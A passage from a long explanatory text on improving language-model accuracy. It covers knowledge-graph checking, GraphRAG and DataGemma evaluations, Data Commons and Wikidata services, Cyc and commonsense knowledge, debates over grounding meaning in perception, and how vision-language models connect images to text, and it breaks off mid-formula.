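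Finally, software can check a finished answer against the graph. It breaks the answer into triples, matches the names to entries in the graph and looks up each triple. If the answer gives Micali's birthplace as Latin America and the graph has Italy, the software can correct it. If the graph has no birthplace for him, the software can't determine whether the answer is right, because of the open-world assumption. The method therefore works best for subjects that the graph covers thoroughly, which are often the ones on which models are already accurate.

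### Graphs that a model extracts from documents

These methods work with any graph, but only some graphs hold checked facts. In curated graphs such as Wikidata and Data Commons, people choose the sources, edit the entries or design the rules for importing data. According to Hogan and colleagues, 95% or even 99% of the facts in the best curated graphs must be correct. But nobody has curated a graph of a typical company's emails and contracts, so many developers use a language model to extract one.

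Microsoft's GraphRAG became the template for this approach. Darren Edge, Ha Trinh and colleagues described it in 2024 in *From Local to Global*. The software splits the documents into chunks of a few hundred words. A language model then lists the people, places, organisations and other things in each chunk, and briefly describes each one and how they are related. The software merges entries with the same name, and the language model condenses their descriptions into one.

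A clustering algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of entries with many links to one another, and divides the larger communities into smaller ones. In a collection of news articles, for example, one community might consist of a company, its directors and the regulators investigating it. The model writes a summary of each community before anyone asks a question.

The summaries are meant for broad questions that no single passage answers, such as what the main themes of the articles are. The model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and rates the draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards the drafts that score zero and passes the best of the others back to the model, which combines them into a final answer. For narrower questions, Microsoft's software has a local search, which starts from the entries closest to the question and collects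 their neighbours and the passages they came from.

None of these steps checks whether a document is right. If the chamber of commerce brochure is in the collection, the model may extract "Alder County, unemployment rate, 2.9%", and the community summary may repeat the figure without mentioning the brochure. The model can also add a relationship that no document states, or the software can merge two people who share a name. Hogan and colleagues judged in early 2025 that programs could not yet extract facts from web text accurately enough for a curated graph. Models have improved since then, but even perfect extraction would copy the brochure's mistake. An extracted graph is best understood as an index that may help a model find and connect what is in the documents.

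A buyer cannot tell from the name "GraphRAG" which kind of graph a product uses. Toor and Mathur (2026), in *Unifying public and private data*, use the name for a system in which software turns questions into path queries on Data Commons, a curated graph.

### DataGemma

In 2024, Google released DataGemma, a set of small open models trained to consult Data Commons. The graph then held more than 250 billion data points from sources such as census bureaus and the United Nations. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, including Guha, built two systems and tested them on 101 questions they had written themselves. They included five questions unrelated to statistics to check that the training had not damaged the models' other abilities.

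In the first system, called retrieval-interleaved generation, the model writes an answer as usual but adds a database question next to each statistic. To train it, the researchers collected about 400 answers that contained statistics. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, inserted the database questions, and the researchers rewrote the bad ones by hand. The questions are in plain English because Data Commons has millions of variables and properties, too many for the model to learn their identifiers.

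When asked about Alder County, such a model might write "4.7%" together with the question "What is the unemployment rate in Alder County?" Separate software turns the question into a query. It finds the variable by embedding search and the place by matching its name. It also uses text patterns to detect requests such as a ranking or a comparison. It then fills in one of a fixed set of templates, such as "How many XX in YY". If this works, the database returns 5.2%, and the user sees both figures, with a source for the one from the database.

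Evaluators who knew Data Commons well checked the figures, using statistical agencies' websites when necessary. The database figure was right 57.7% of the time with the smaller model and 58.8% with the larger one. The models' own figures were right 4.9% and 16.7% of the time. Subtracting the cases in which both were right gives the following breakdown:

| Which figure was right | 7-billion-parameter model (366 figures) | 27-billion-parameter model (114 figures) |
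|---|---|---|
| Only the database's | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Only the model's | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Neither | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The published percentages leave about 7% of the figures unclassified. Replacing the model's figure with the database's would have corrected far more errors than it introduced, but the database's figure would still have been wrong about 40% of the time.

The main problem was retrieving the right statistics, rather than the official statistics themselves. In 26.5% of cases for the smaller model and 21.1% for the larger, the software that interprets questions returned a figure that was only somewhat related to the one requested, often because Data Commons lacked the right one. In another 7%, the model's question didn't properly describe the statistic. This weakens the argument that a graph returns nothing when it lacks the answer. The database itself may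 work that way, but the software that interprets questions looked for the closest match, much as a document search does.

The second system retrieves tables before the model answers. A small model turns the user's question into several simpler ones in a form that Data Commons accepts, such as "What is [metric] in [place]?" The software then gives the matching tables to Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original question. Some questions need a lot of data, such as a comparison of all American states over many years, so the input averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000.

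| | Tables chosen by 9-billion-parameter model | Tables chosen by 27-billion-parameter model | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with statistics | 24% | 29% | 9% |
| Statistical claims | 210 | 190 | 28 |
| Accurate statistical claims | 98.6% | 98.9% | 39% |

The 99% measures faithfulness to the retrieved table, because the evaluators compared each figure with that table. A figure copied correctly from a table about the wrong year would count as accurate. Gemini on its own had no table, so the evaluators must have judged its 28 claims in some other way, and the 39% and 99% are not directly comparable. The 99% is still good evidence that the model could copy figures reliably from very long inputs.

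The model was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the figures. 72% of its inferences were accurate with the first set of tables and 76% with the second. Some of the inaccurate ones were wrong, such as a list of the top five countries that left one out. Others went beyond the data, such as the inference from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families.

Coverage was the larger limitation. More than 70% of the questions received no answer based on Data Commons figures, usually because the graph lacked the data or the small model had generated a query for the wrong data. In about one failure in ten, the software retrieved tables but Gemini did not use them. Missing data would be a bigger problem outside the United States, where Data Commons had few figures below the national level.

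People unfamiliar with the project compared the answers side by side. When the second system used its tables, raters preferred its answer to Gemini's unaided one in 92% of 24 cases with the smaller question-writing model and in all 29 cases with the larger one. They preferred the first system's answers 62% of the time with the smaller model and 76% with the larger. The researchers suspect that raters like answers with statistics, so these preferences are weak evidence of accuracy.

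### What Data Commons and Wikidata offer models now

DataGemma needed specially trained models, but since 2025 both Data Commons and Wikidata have offered connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents call outside tools and databases. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, announced the Data Commons version that September. An agent can use it, for instance, to find out what health data exist for Africa and then request the figures for a report. At first developers had to run the server on their own computers, but Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, announced a free version that Google hosts.

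Data Commons has also grown to more than 400 billion data points from over 100 providers. Toor and Mathur describe its move in 2026 to a graph database, which can follow a chain such as continent, country, state, county and city when it receives a query. Google previously relied on results it had computed in advance. Companies can run a private copy of the platform and combine their own data with public data, such as sales records with employment figures.

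In September 2026 the United Nations launched its own platform on Google's software. According to UNECA's *New UN system platform puts millions of data points at users' fingertips* (2026), people can search nearly 44 million data points in everyday language and trace them to their source. AI systems can also connect to the platform through MCP, according to a Ukrainian news report, Sizov's *The UN turns to Google to prepare its global data for AI agents* (2026). At launch, the platform had data from almost 20 of the 26 participating UN bodies.

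Sizov also describes a test by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that helps explain the UN's interest. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more than 133,000 answers to questions about global development figures, averaging 21.2% accuracy. About three in five answers contained no acceptable figure, often because the model declined to give one, which implies that nearly half of the figures the models did give were wrong. When UNICEF repeated the questions about two days later, models that gave a number both times gave the same one only about half the time. The best models are now well ahead of all six.

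Wikidata's main new service is a search index based on embeddings. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) announced it in October 2025, with support for English, French and Arabic. It combines vector search, keyword search and a reranker. Wikidata had about 119 million entries, and The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reported that the team had converted 30 million of them into vectors for the index. An edit to Wikidata changes an entry's vector only when someone recomputes it, although Wikimedia Deutschland advertises the service as always up to date.

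Wikidata also has an MCP server. According to a conference page, pretalx's *Philippe Saadé*, it lets a model search for entries by meaning or by keyword. A model can therefore look up the identifier for the city of Caracas before writing a query, instead of relying on its memory of the number.

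## The view that common sense must be supplied explicitly

A knowledge graph can supply Manuel Blum's birthplace, but probably not the fact that he is younger than his mother, because few editors would think to enter it. The text that language models learn from has the same gap, since people wrote it for readers who already knew such things. Some researchers conclude that developers must supply common sense explicitly. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor there, have argued this for more than a decade. Douglas Lenat spent almost four decades writing common sense down as logic. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, agrees with them about the problem but would write common sense down in ordinary language.

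### What writers leave out

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that ChatGPT answered incorrectly when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They write that a web search on whether people believe this returns tens of millions of pages about related questions but no answer, because nobody needs to be told. In a 2023 talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi compares such knowledge to dark matter, which is invisible but affects what people can see. She told GPT-4 that five pieces of clothing took five hours to dry in the sun and asked how long 30 would take. It answered 30 hours. She argues that children get such questions right without reading a trillion words.

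Researchers call the habit of leaving out the obvious reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitised books. So for every 100 mentions of a yellow banana there are 432 of a green one. To estimate an object's colour from text, they divide the count for one colour by the count for all colours. With only these two colours, the estimate is

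P(green | banana) = 432 ÷ (432 + 100) = 0.81.

A model that copied these frequencies would treat four bananas in five as green, even if no book contained a false statement. Writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual or matters to the story, so the counts don't measure how common each colour is.

Paik and colleagues then asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. In the digitised books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. For objects with one typical colour, the colour mentioned most often in the books matched the workers' first choice only 44% of the time. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, matched it 43% of the time.

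Scale seems to help. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3, on typical colours and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. A larger model can presumably use evidence that is less direct, such as a passage explaining that green bananas are unripe.

Colour is an easy case, though, because people do sometimes mention it. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a robot waiter that picks up a wine glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour the wine, but hardly any text explains this, and there are countless equally rare situations. It would have to infer what to do from more general knowledge. In a later essay, *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*,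 Davis and Marcus acknowledge that newer models had stopped making GPT-3's mistakes, but argue that fixing individual mistakes does not solve the problem because new ones keep appearing. They cite a model's answer from late 2024 that implied an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth.

### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984. He and R. V. Guha, who later founded Data Commons, wrote a book about it in 1990. By 2023 the project had taken about 2,000 person-years, and its staff had written tens of millions of assertions by hand.

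To find out what to write, the staff examined ordinary sentences for knowledge the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "roof" replaced "head". The staff would therefore record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalise the first fact to "animals have heads".

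Cyc's language, CycL, can express much more than a triple can, including statements about everything of a certain kind and statements about what one person believes another is planning. In standard logical notation, the assertion that people love their children is:

```
(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))
```

In words, any person *x* who is a parent of *y* loves *y*. An inference engine, a program that derives conclusions from such assertions, can combine this one with others. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To work out whether the person is smiling, the engine assumes that they are not and looks for a contradiction:

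1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that the daughter walked.
3. She had never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

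The steps also serve as the explanation, and an auditor can check where each rule came from. But the rules are only usually true. If each of the six rules used here held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 74% of cases. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of such rules can lead to errors.

Speed is another difficulty. A general-purpose theorem prover timed out on more than a million Cyc queries in a row, and Cyc's developers eventually switched it off. They rely instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so a single lookup can establish that Austin is in the Milky Way.

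### Do the rules ever end?

The standard objection is that nobody could write down all the rules, and that the rules conflict. Asim Munawar, who works on combining neural and symbolic AI at IBM, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed". In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Even a rule that people love their children, for example, has exceptions.

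Lenat and Marcus answer the first part of the objection by arguing that one general rule can replace many specific ones. Writing a separate rule for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, such as that a moose is not a mouse, would take on the order of 100 million rules. Cyc's staff instead imported the biological classification and added the single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

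They answer the second part with defaults and contexts. A Cyc rule can have exceptions, and those exceptions can have their own. When two arguments conflict, the engine uses the more specific one. If Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home, but if he also lives in Vitoria, where most people in the example speak Basque, the engine concludes that he probably speaks Basque. Contexts, which Cyc calls microtheories, keep apart statements that would contradict each other. For example, Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real world.

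This is a good answer to the claim that conflicting rules must break the system, but it does not show that Cyc has enough rules or can select the right context for an unfamiliar question. Even in a simple case, it is hard to decide how general a rule should be. Davis and Marcus point out that sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole, while sticking one into water makes a hole that fills immediately.

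They were also frustrated that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. The project's original goal was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles and the background knowledge needed to understand them, but it seemed to have dropped this goal without announcing it. Outside researchers who tried a version of Cyc found more than 20,000 microtheories, nested up to 50 levels deep in places, and some almost empty. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside its own company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

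### Common sense in ordinary language

ConceptNet avoids both the secrecy and the cost of experts by collecting everyday facts from the public. Each entry is a link between two words or phrases, such as:

```
cake  AtLocation  oven
```

Davis and Marcus found the results more sensible than facts software had extracted from the web, but still "a bit of a mess". Some links always hold and others hold only occasionally, but the network doesn't mark which are which. It has links for a cake being in the oven and for someone eating it, though the two don't normally happen at the same time. It also uses "cook" for both a person and an activity, and lists both cooks and cakes as useful for satisfying hunger. They joke that a robot relying on these links might fricassee the cook.

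Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, argues that ordinary language is still the better medium. Logic requires someone to define every concept in advance, while language can describe situations that nobody anticipated. Most everyday reasoning is also a guess at the best explanation, which new information can overturn, so a system that accepts only guaranteed conclusions would miss most of it. (Cyc's default rules partly meet this second point.)

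ATOMIC, the collection Choi's group uses, has more than 1.3 million everyday rules and facts, many of them if-then statements about events. Maarten Sap and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with the example that if one person compliments another, the other will likely return the compliment. Other entries cover why someone did something, or what they needed to do first.

ATOMIC's 1.3 million entries cover few everyday situations, so researchers used them to train COMET, a language model that writes new ones. Given an event and a type of question, such as what the person wanted, COMET generates an answer. Choi entered "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", a situation that ATOMIC does not cover. COMET generated that Gary wanted "to start a fire" and that beforehand he needed "to get a lighter". The first inference is right. The second is a sensible guess about people who light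 fires, but Gary already had matches. COMET can cover far more situations than a fixed list, but nobody has checked each statement it generates.

Choi's colleagues later had GPT-3 generate a collection like ATOMIC, and she reports that it surpassed the human-written one in scale, quality and diversity. This somewhat weakens the case for writing common sense by hand, because it suggests that a model trained mostly on ordinary text had already learned much of it. Choi argues in the 2023 talk that models acquire this knowledge only as a by-product of predicting words. Writing it out lets people inspect it, correct it and use it to train other models.

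A system can also give such entries to a language model while it answers. The simplest method is retrieval, as with documents or triples. Software looks up entries that mention the things and events in the question and adds them to the prompt as sentences. With COMET, the software can generate statements about the situation instead of looking them up.

Neither method ensures that the added statements are the ones the model needs. Choi asked GPT-4 whether cycling over a bridge suspended over nails and broken glass would cause a flat tyre, and it answered that one was highly likely. An entry stating that nails puncture tyres would match this question well and support the wrong answer. The correct answer depends on inferring that the bridge keeps the tyres away from the nails. Lenat and Marcus would have a logic engine make such inferences from the latest statements in a conversation and pass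 the conclusions to the model.

### Pairing a language model with Cyc

That is one of five ways Lenat and Marcus propose to combine a language model with a system like Cyc. Broadly, the model would handle conversation and suggest new facts, and Cyc would check the model's claims, draw further conclusions and explain them.

Each system would check the other's output. A claim from the language model would be suspect if Cyc could find no argument for it, and a conclusion from Cyc would be suspect if almost nothing like it appeared in human writing. Cyc could also improve the training text by generating millions or billions of obvious truths that people leave out, and by removing or correcting statements it infers to be false.

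In return, the model would translate English sentences into CycL as candidate assertions. Cyc would repair the translations and test whether it could already prove or disprove them. Lenat and Marcus tried the first step with GPT-3, using a question that began "Did you touch a blue object" and specified Paris and a date in 2022. The output looked almost right, but it made the date the subject of "touch" and included nothing for "you". Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, called the result "absolutely garbage" and took it as evidence that simply joining the two kinds of system is pointless. Lenat and Marcus thought it might be close enough for Cyc to repair.

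Their example of explanation comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, on patients' genes and diseases. Statistical analysis had produced many unreliable links between mutations and diseases. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes, for instance from a mutation through a protein to bone loss. Such a chain usually implied another effect, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could check for in the patient database.

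Lenat and Marcus propose pairing a language model with Cyc but report no test of the combination. GPT-3's mistakes are weak evidence against the proposal, since the model dates from 2020. A more basic difficulty is that Cyc can check a sentence only after something has translated it correctly into Cyc's formal language, and Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's own understanding of English is often not good enough. To catch a plausible but invented unemployment rate, Cyc would also have to look up the figure in a database, as it does for most particular facts.

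### The neural-symbolic argument in 2025 and 2026

The pairing with Cyc is one version of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks, such as language models, with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that reliable answers about the world require an explicit model of it, and that neurosymbolic systems can provide one. It calls the approach "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient. One of its examples is Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a separate solver computes the answer. Because the formulas come from the question, Logic-LM doesn't need a permanent, hand-written store of common sense.

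Marcus now thinks the leading companies have adopted the idea. Marcus (2025) points out in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better when they could use tools such as a Python interpreter. In April 2026 he made a similar argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after its source code leaked. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it a large if-then structure with 486 branch points.

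The next day, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus described a Tufts University experiment in which robots solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which the system had not seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed every time. Marcus notes that the system's designers built it for this particular task.

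These results are good evidence that exact tools help neural networks with exact tasks, but much weaker evidence for writing common sense down, because neither a Python interpreter nor an if-then structure that controls a coding agent contains the fact that cats breathe. Belle and Marcus themselves mention a debate over whether a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as a logic solver. Marcus calls the combination only a starting point, with knowledge, reasoning and world models still to be added.

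Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that methods using more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. He told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". But when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, the vast majority said no.

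Experiments may not settle the narrower question of common sense soon. Davis and Marcus argued in 2015 that a small amount of it may help little, because each situation that requires it is rare, and that the benefits may come only once much of the work is done. If they are right, an unfinished system would give disappointing results whether or not a finished one would work.

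## The view that words need perception to have meaning

Cyc's rules connect words only to other words. The rule that people love their children links "person", "parent" and "love", but nothing in the program links "person" to any actual person. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought this was why programs built on hand-written knowledge make absurd mistakes. A program might describe a scene well and then fail to infer that a telephone stays in the room after its user hangs up and leaves. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares adding more rules to looking up a few more words in a dictionary written in a language one can't read.

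Harnad was writing about rule-based programs. The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller have since made a similar argument about language models. The computer scientist Yann LeCun also thinks text is not enough, mainly because it leaves out much of how the physical world behaves.

### The Chinese dictionary

Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. You would look up every word in every definition and never reach one you understood. Harnad thought an adult might just manage it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts, but that someone with no first language could not. He added in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature would not help, so the argument also applies to a program with far more text than a dictionary.

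The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, not just for the people who interpret its output. In Harnad's solution, the system keeps internal copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and uses them to judge how alike two horses look. It also learns which features distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested using a neural network to learn these features. The word "horse" then names whatever has them.

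Other words can get their meaning from words grounded in perception. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after learning that a zebra is a horse with stripes. So only a basic vocabulary needs to be linked directly to perception.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a stored image is just another representation. Linking the word "horse" to it connects two representations inside the system but doesn't explain what makes either one about horses. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a neural network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have much richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world.

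Harnad accepted part of this, writing that an internal copy of a horse no more means a horse than a camera's image does. His test was whether the whole system could tell apart, identify and describe the things its words refer to, so it covers what the system can do as well as what it contains.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that a model cannot learn M from text alone, however much there is.

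Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

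Bender and Koller's prediction about what text-only systems could do has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later models often give plausible answers about things like coconut catapults. But Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus's messages make sense only because the castaway interprets them, and better answers don't refute that claim.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts and does not depend on reference in the way the octopus argument requires. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of justice, prime numbers and quarks, which people do not learn about by looking at them. Text contains a great deal of information about how concepts relate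 to each other.

This is persuasive for "prime number" but less so for "coconut". Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, and that something outside the network must determine which one fits our world. For example, the concepts in a well-planned fantasy novel can be coherent without fitting our world.

They would connect a language model's words to the world through other people. Few of us have handled enriched uranium, but we can refer to it because we learned the word from a chain of speakers that goes back to people who have. A language model could be another link in that chain. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar argument, which *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates with the Andromeda galaxy.

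Coelho Mollo and Millière add the condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke can't be mistaken. Predicting the next token doesn't obviously meet this condition, because success depends only on which token came next. They argue that training on human feedback may meet it when raters reward truthful answers, because the model then acquires a function that depends on the facts and that it can fail to perform. They don't claim that such a model understands anything. Their argument seems to require raters who reward truth itself, not just answers that sound true.

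Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, thinks both sides have reached their conclusions too soon. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise her view that objections about missing grounding are premature until researchers have characterised the models' internal representations. Some text-only models, for example, arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, though Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that such a match does not establish reference by itself. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-technology researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

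### A formal version

Bender and Koller also considered a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub but never shown what any of them does. They argued that it could not learn to run a program. Critics pointed out that programs often contain tests, such as `assert x == 3`, which specify what a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller accepted that such tests provide partial grounding if the learner can recognise and interpret them.

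Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much meaning a perfect learner could acquire from these tests. Their learner can test whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if it can represent each expression in a way that lets a program determine, in any context, whether two expressions are equal.

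If an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one with the same value as the expression, and records that string's position. "2+6" and "5+3" then get the same position, and "2+7" gets a different one.

This can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues give an example that comes down to this program:

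```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program sets a value for `n`, while `M` is a fixed number that the learner is never told and that may be infinite. The learner has to work out when `leq()` equals `True`. If it tries every `n` up to 1,000 and finds the two equal each time, `M` could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case `leq()` and `True` differ from `n` = 1,001 onwards. However many values the learner checks without finding a difference, they could still differ at the next one.

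The proof is sound, but it is weak evidence that learners need perception. Watching the program run would not help either, because no finite number of observations could show that `M` is infinite. The standard is also very strict, since one mistake counts as failure. If `n` could not exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would find the boundary. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

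*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports an experiment in which models trained only on expressions from a simple logical language could consistently evaluate and compare them when their values did not depend on context. Models did substantially worse when the researchers let values depend on context and kept everything else the same.

### Levels of experience

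Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, treat grounding as a matter of degree. They describe five levels of experience a system could learn from: a small collection of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. As an example, they ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system with a small text collection might learn only that all three can be held. Internet text might add that oranges and baseballs roll. Video could show that an orange is softer than a baseball, but might mislead about how much force each can take, because people treat baseballs roughly. A robot that handled them could learn that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture, and that the orange and the banana both have peel and can be eaten.

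Unlike the dictionary and octopus arguments, this one leads to a prediction about performance. Bisk and colleagues expect an ideal system with perception to handle rare situations better than any text-only system, such as judging whether a particular car will fit through a particular tunnel. They expect the same system to struggle with whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee, because it has never thrown one. Both the orange and the frisbee questions are now on the internet, so a correct answer from a current model would prove little.

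For the social level, Bender and Koller cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the object with them, but not from one speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it may not apply to language models, which have learned grammar from text in a way that no child does.

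According to Xie and Alanwar, Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argue in *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) that models trained on text come close to human judgments of which words are similar, but miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry for people. Xie and Alanwar themselves think text can teach a model how words relate, but that the content of many words comes from the senses. They compare such a model to people born blind, who mostly agree with sighted people about what animals look like but differ on colour. This suggests that text can convey a lot about appearance, though not everything.

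### From meaning to truth

None of these arguments alone implies that a model with perception will make fewer false claims. An economist who has always lived in Alder County can misremember its unemployment rate as 4.7%, even though her words are as well grounded as anyone's. A text-only model can output the correct rate, 5.2%, and a reader will see a true sentence whether or not the model meant anything by it.

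Several participants in the debate acknowledge the difference between meaning and accuracy. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what speakers intend with the facts, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that representing something requires the possibility of being wrong, regardless of how often errors occur. For example, prey animals may often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. Harnad wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for people modelling the mind. If ungrounded symbols could do everything AI developers wanted, he saw no reason to demand that they have meaning of their own, though he thought grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

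An argument from meaning to accuracy also requires that learning from perception changes what a model says and makes its statements true more often. *Grounded and Well-rounded* (Mickus, Zosa and Paperno, 2023) distinguishes weak from strong grounding. In weak grounding, one part of the system converts text or images into a common form, and another part then does the task in the same way for both. Such a model can answer questions about a picture, but perception need not have changed how it answers a question without one. In strong grounding, perception also changes how the model processes text. One possible result that Mickus and colleagues mention is fewer hallucinations about visible properties, even when the input does not describe them. In their experiments, models trained on video or Chinese captions as well as English text made different predictions from English text than equally accurate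 models trained on English text alone. Mickus and colleagues count this as evidence for strong grounding, but the difference was very small, and different predictions are not necessarily more accurate.

Even if words need perception to have meaning, perception could correct only some false claims. A model might learn from text that most bananas are green because of what writers choose to mention. Photographs of ripe bananas could correct that impression, but they could not correct a wrong unemployment rate in a brochure. The model must also use the images it is given. When Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed, many of the answers copied the text.

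### How developers connect images to a language model

A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, usually has an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. In a typical design, software resizes the image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in 14 rows of 14. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its 256 pixels.

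The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adjusts it based on the other patches. A patch of brown fur, for example, can get a different vector depending on whether a dog's head or a horse's head is nearby. The connecting network then converts these vectors to the length of the language model's token vectors. The language model receives them alongside the tokens of the user's question and predicts an answer one token at a time, as usual.

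Developers train the combined system on captioned images, then on questions and answers about images. Sometimes they leave the language model's weights unchanged and train only the connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by Merullo and colleagues in which a simple linear connection was often enough to produce accurate captions. Google built PaLM-E by joining a language model trained on text to an encoder trained on images, then training the combined model on sequences that mixed text and images. Other developers train one model on text and images from the start.

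Many encoders learn first from a contrastive objective, which OpenAI used for a 2021 model called CLIP. Training gives the encoder a batch of images and their captions, and a second encoder turns the captions into vectors. The aim is to make each image's vector more similar to its own caption's than to the other captions in the batch, and likewise for each caption. With *N* pairs, the penalty is

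L = −(1 ÷ 2*N*) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

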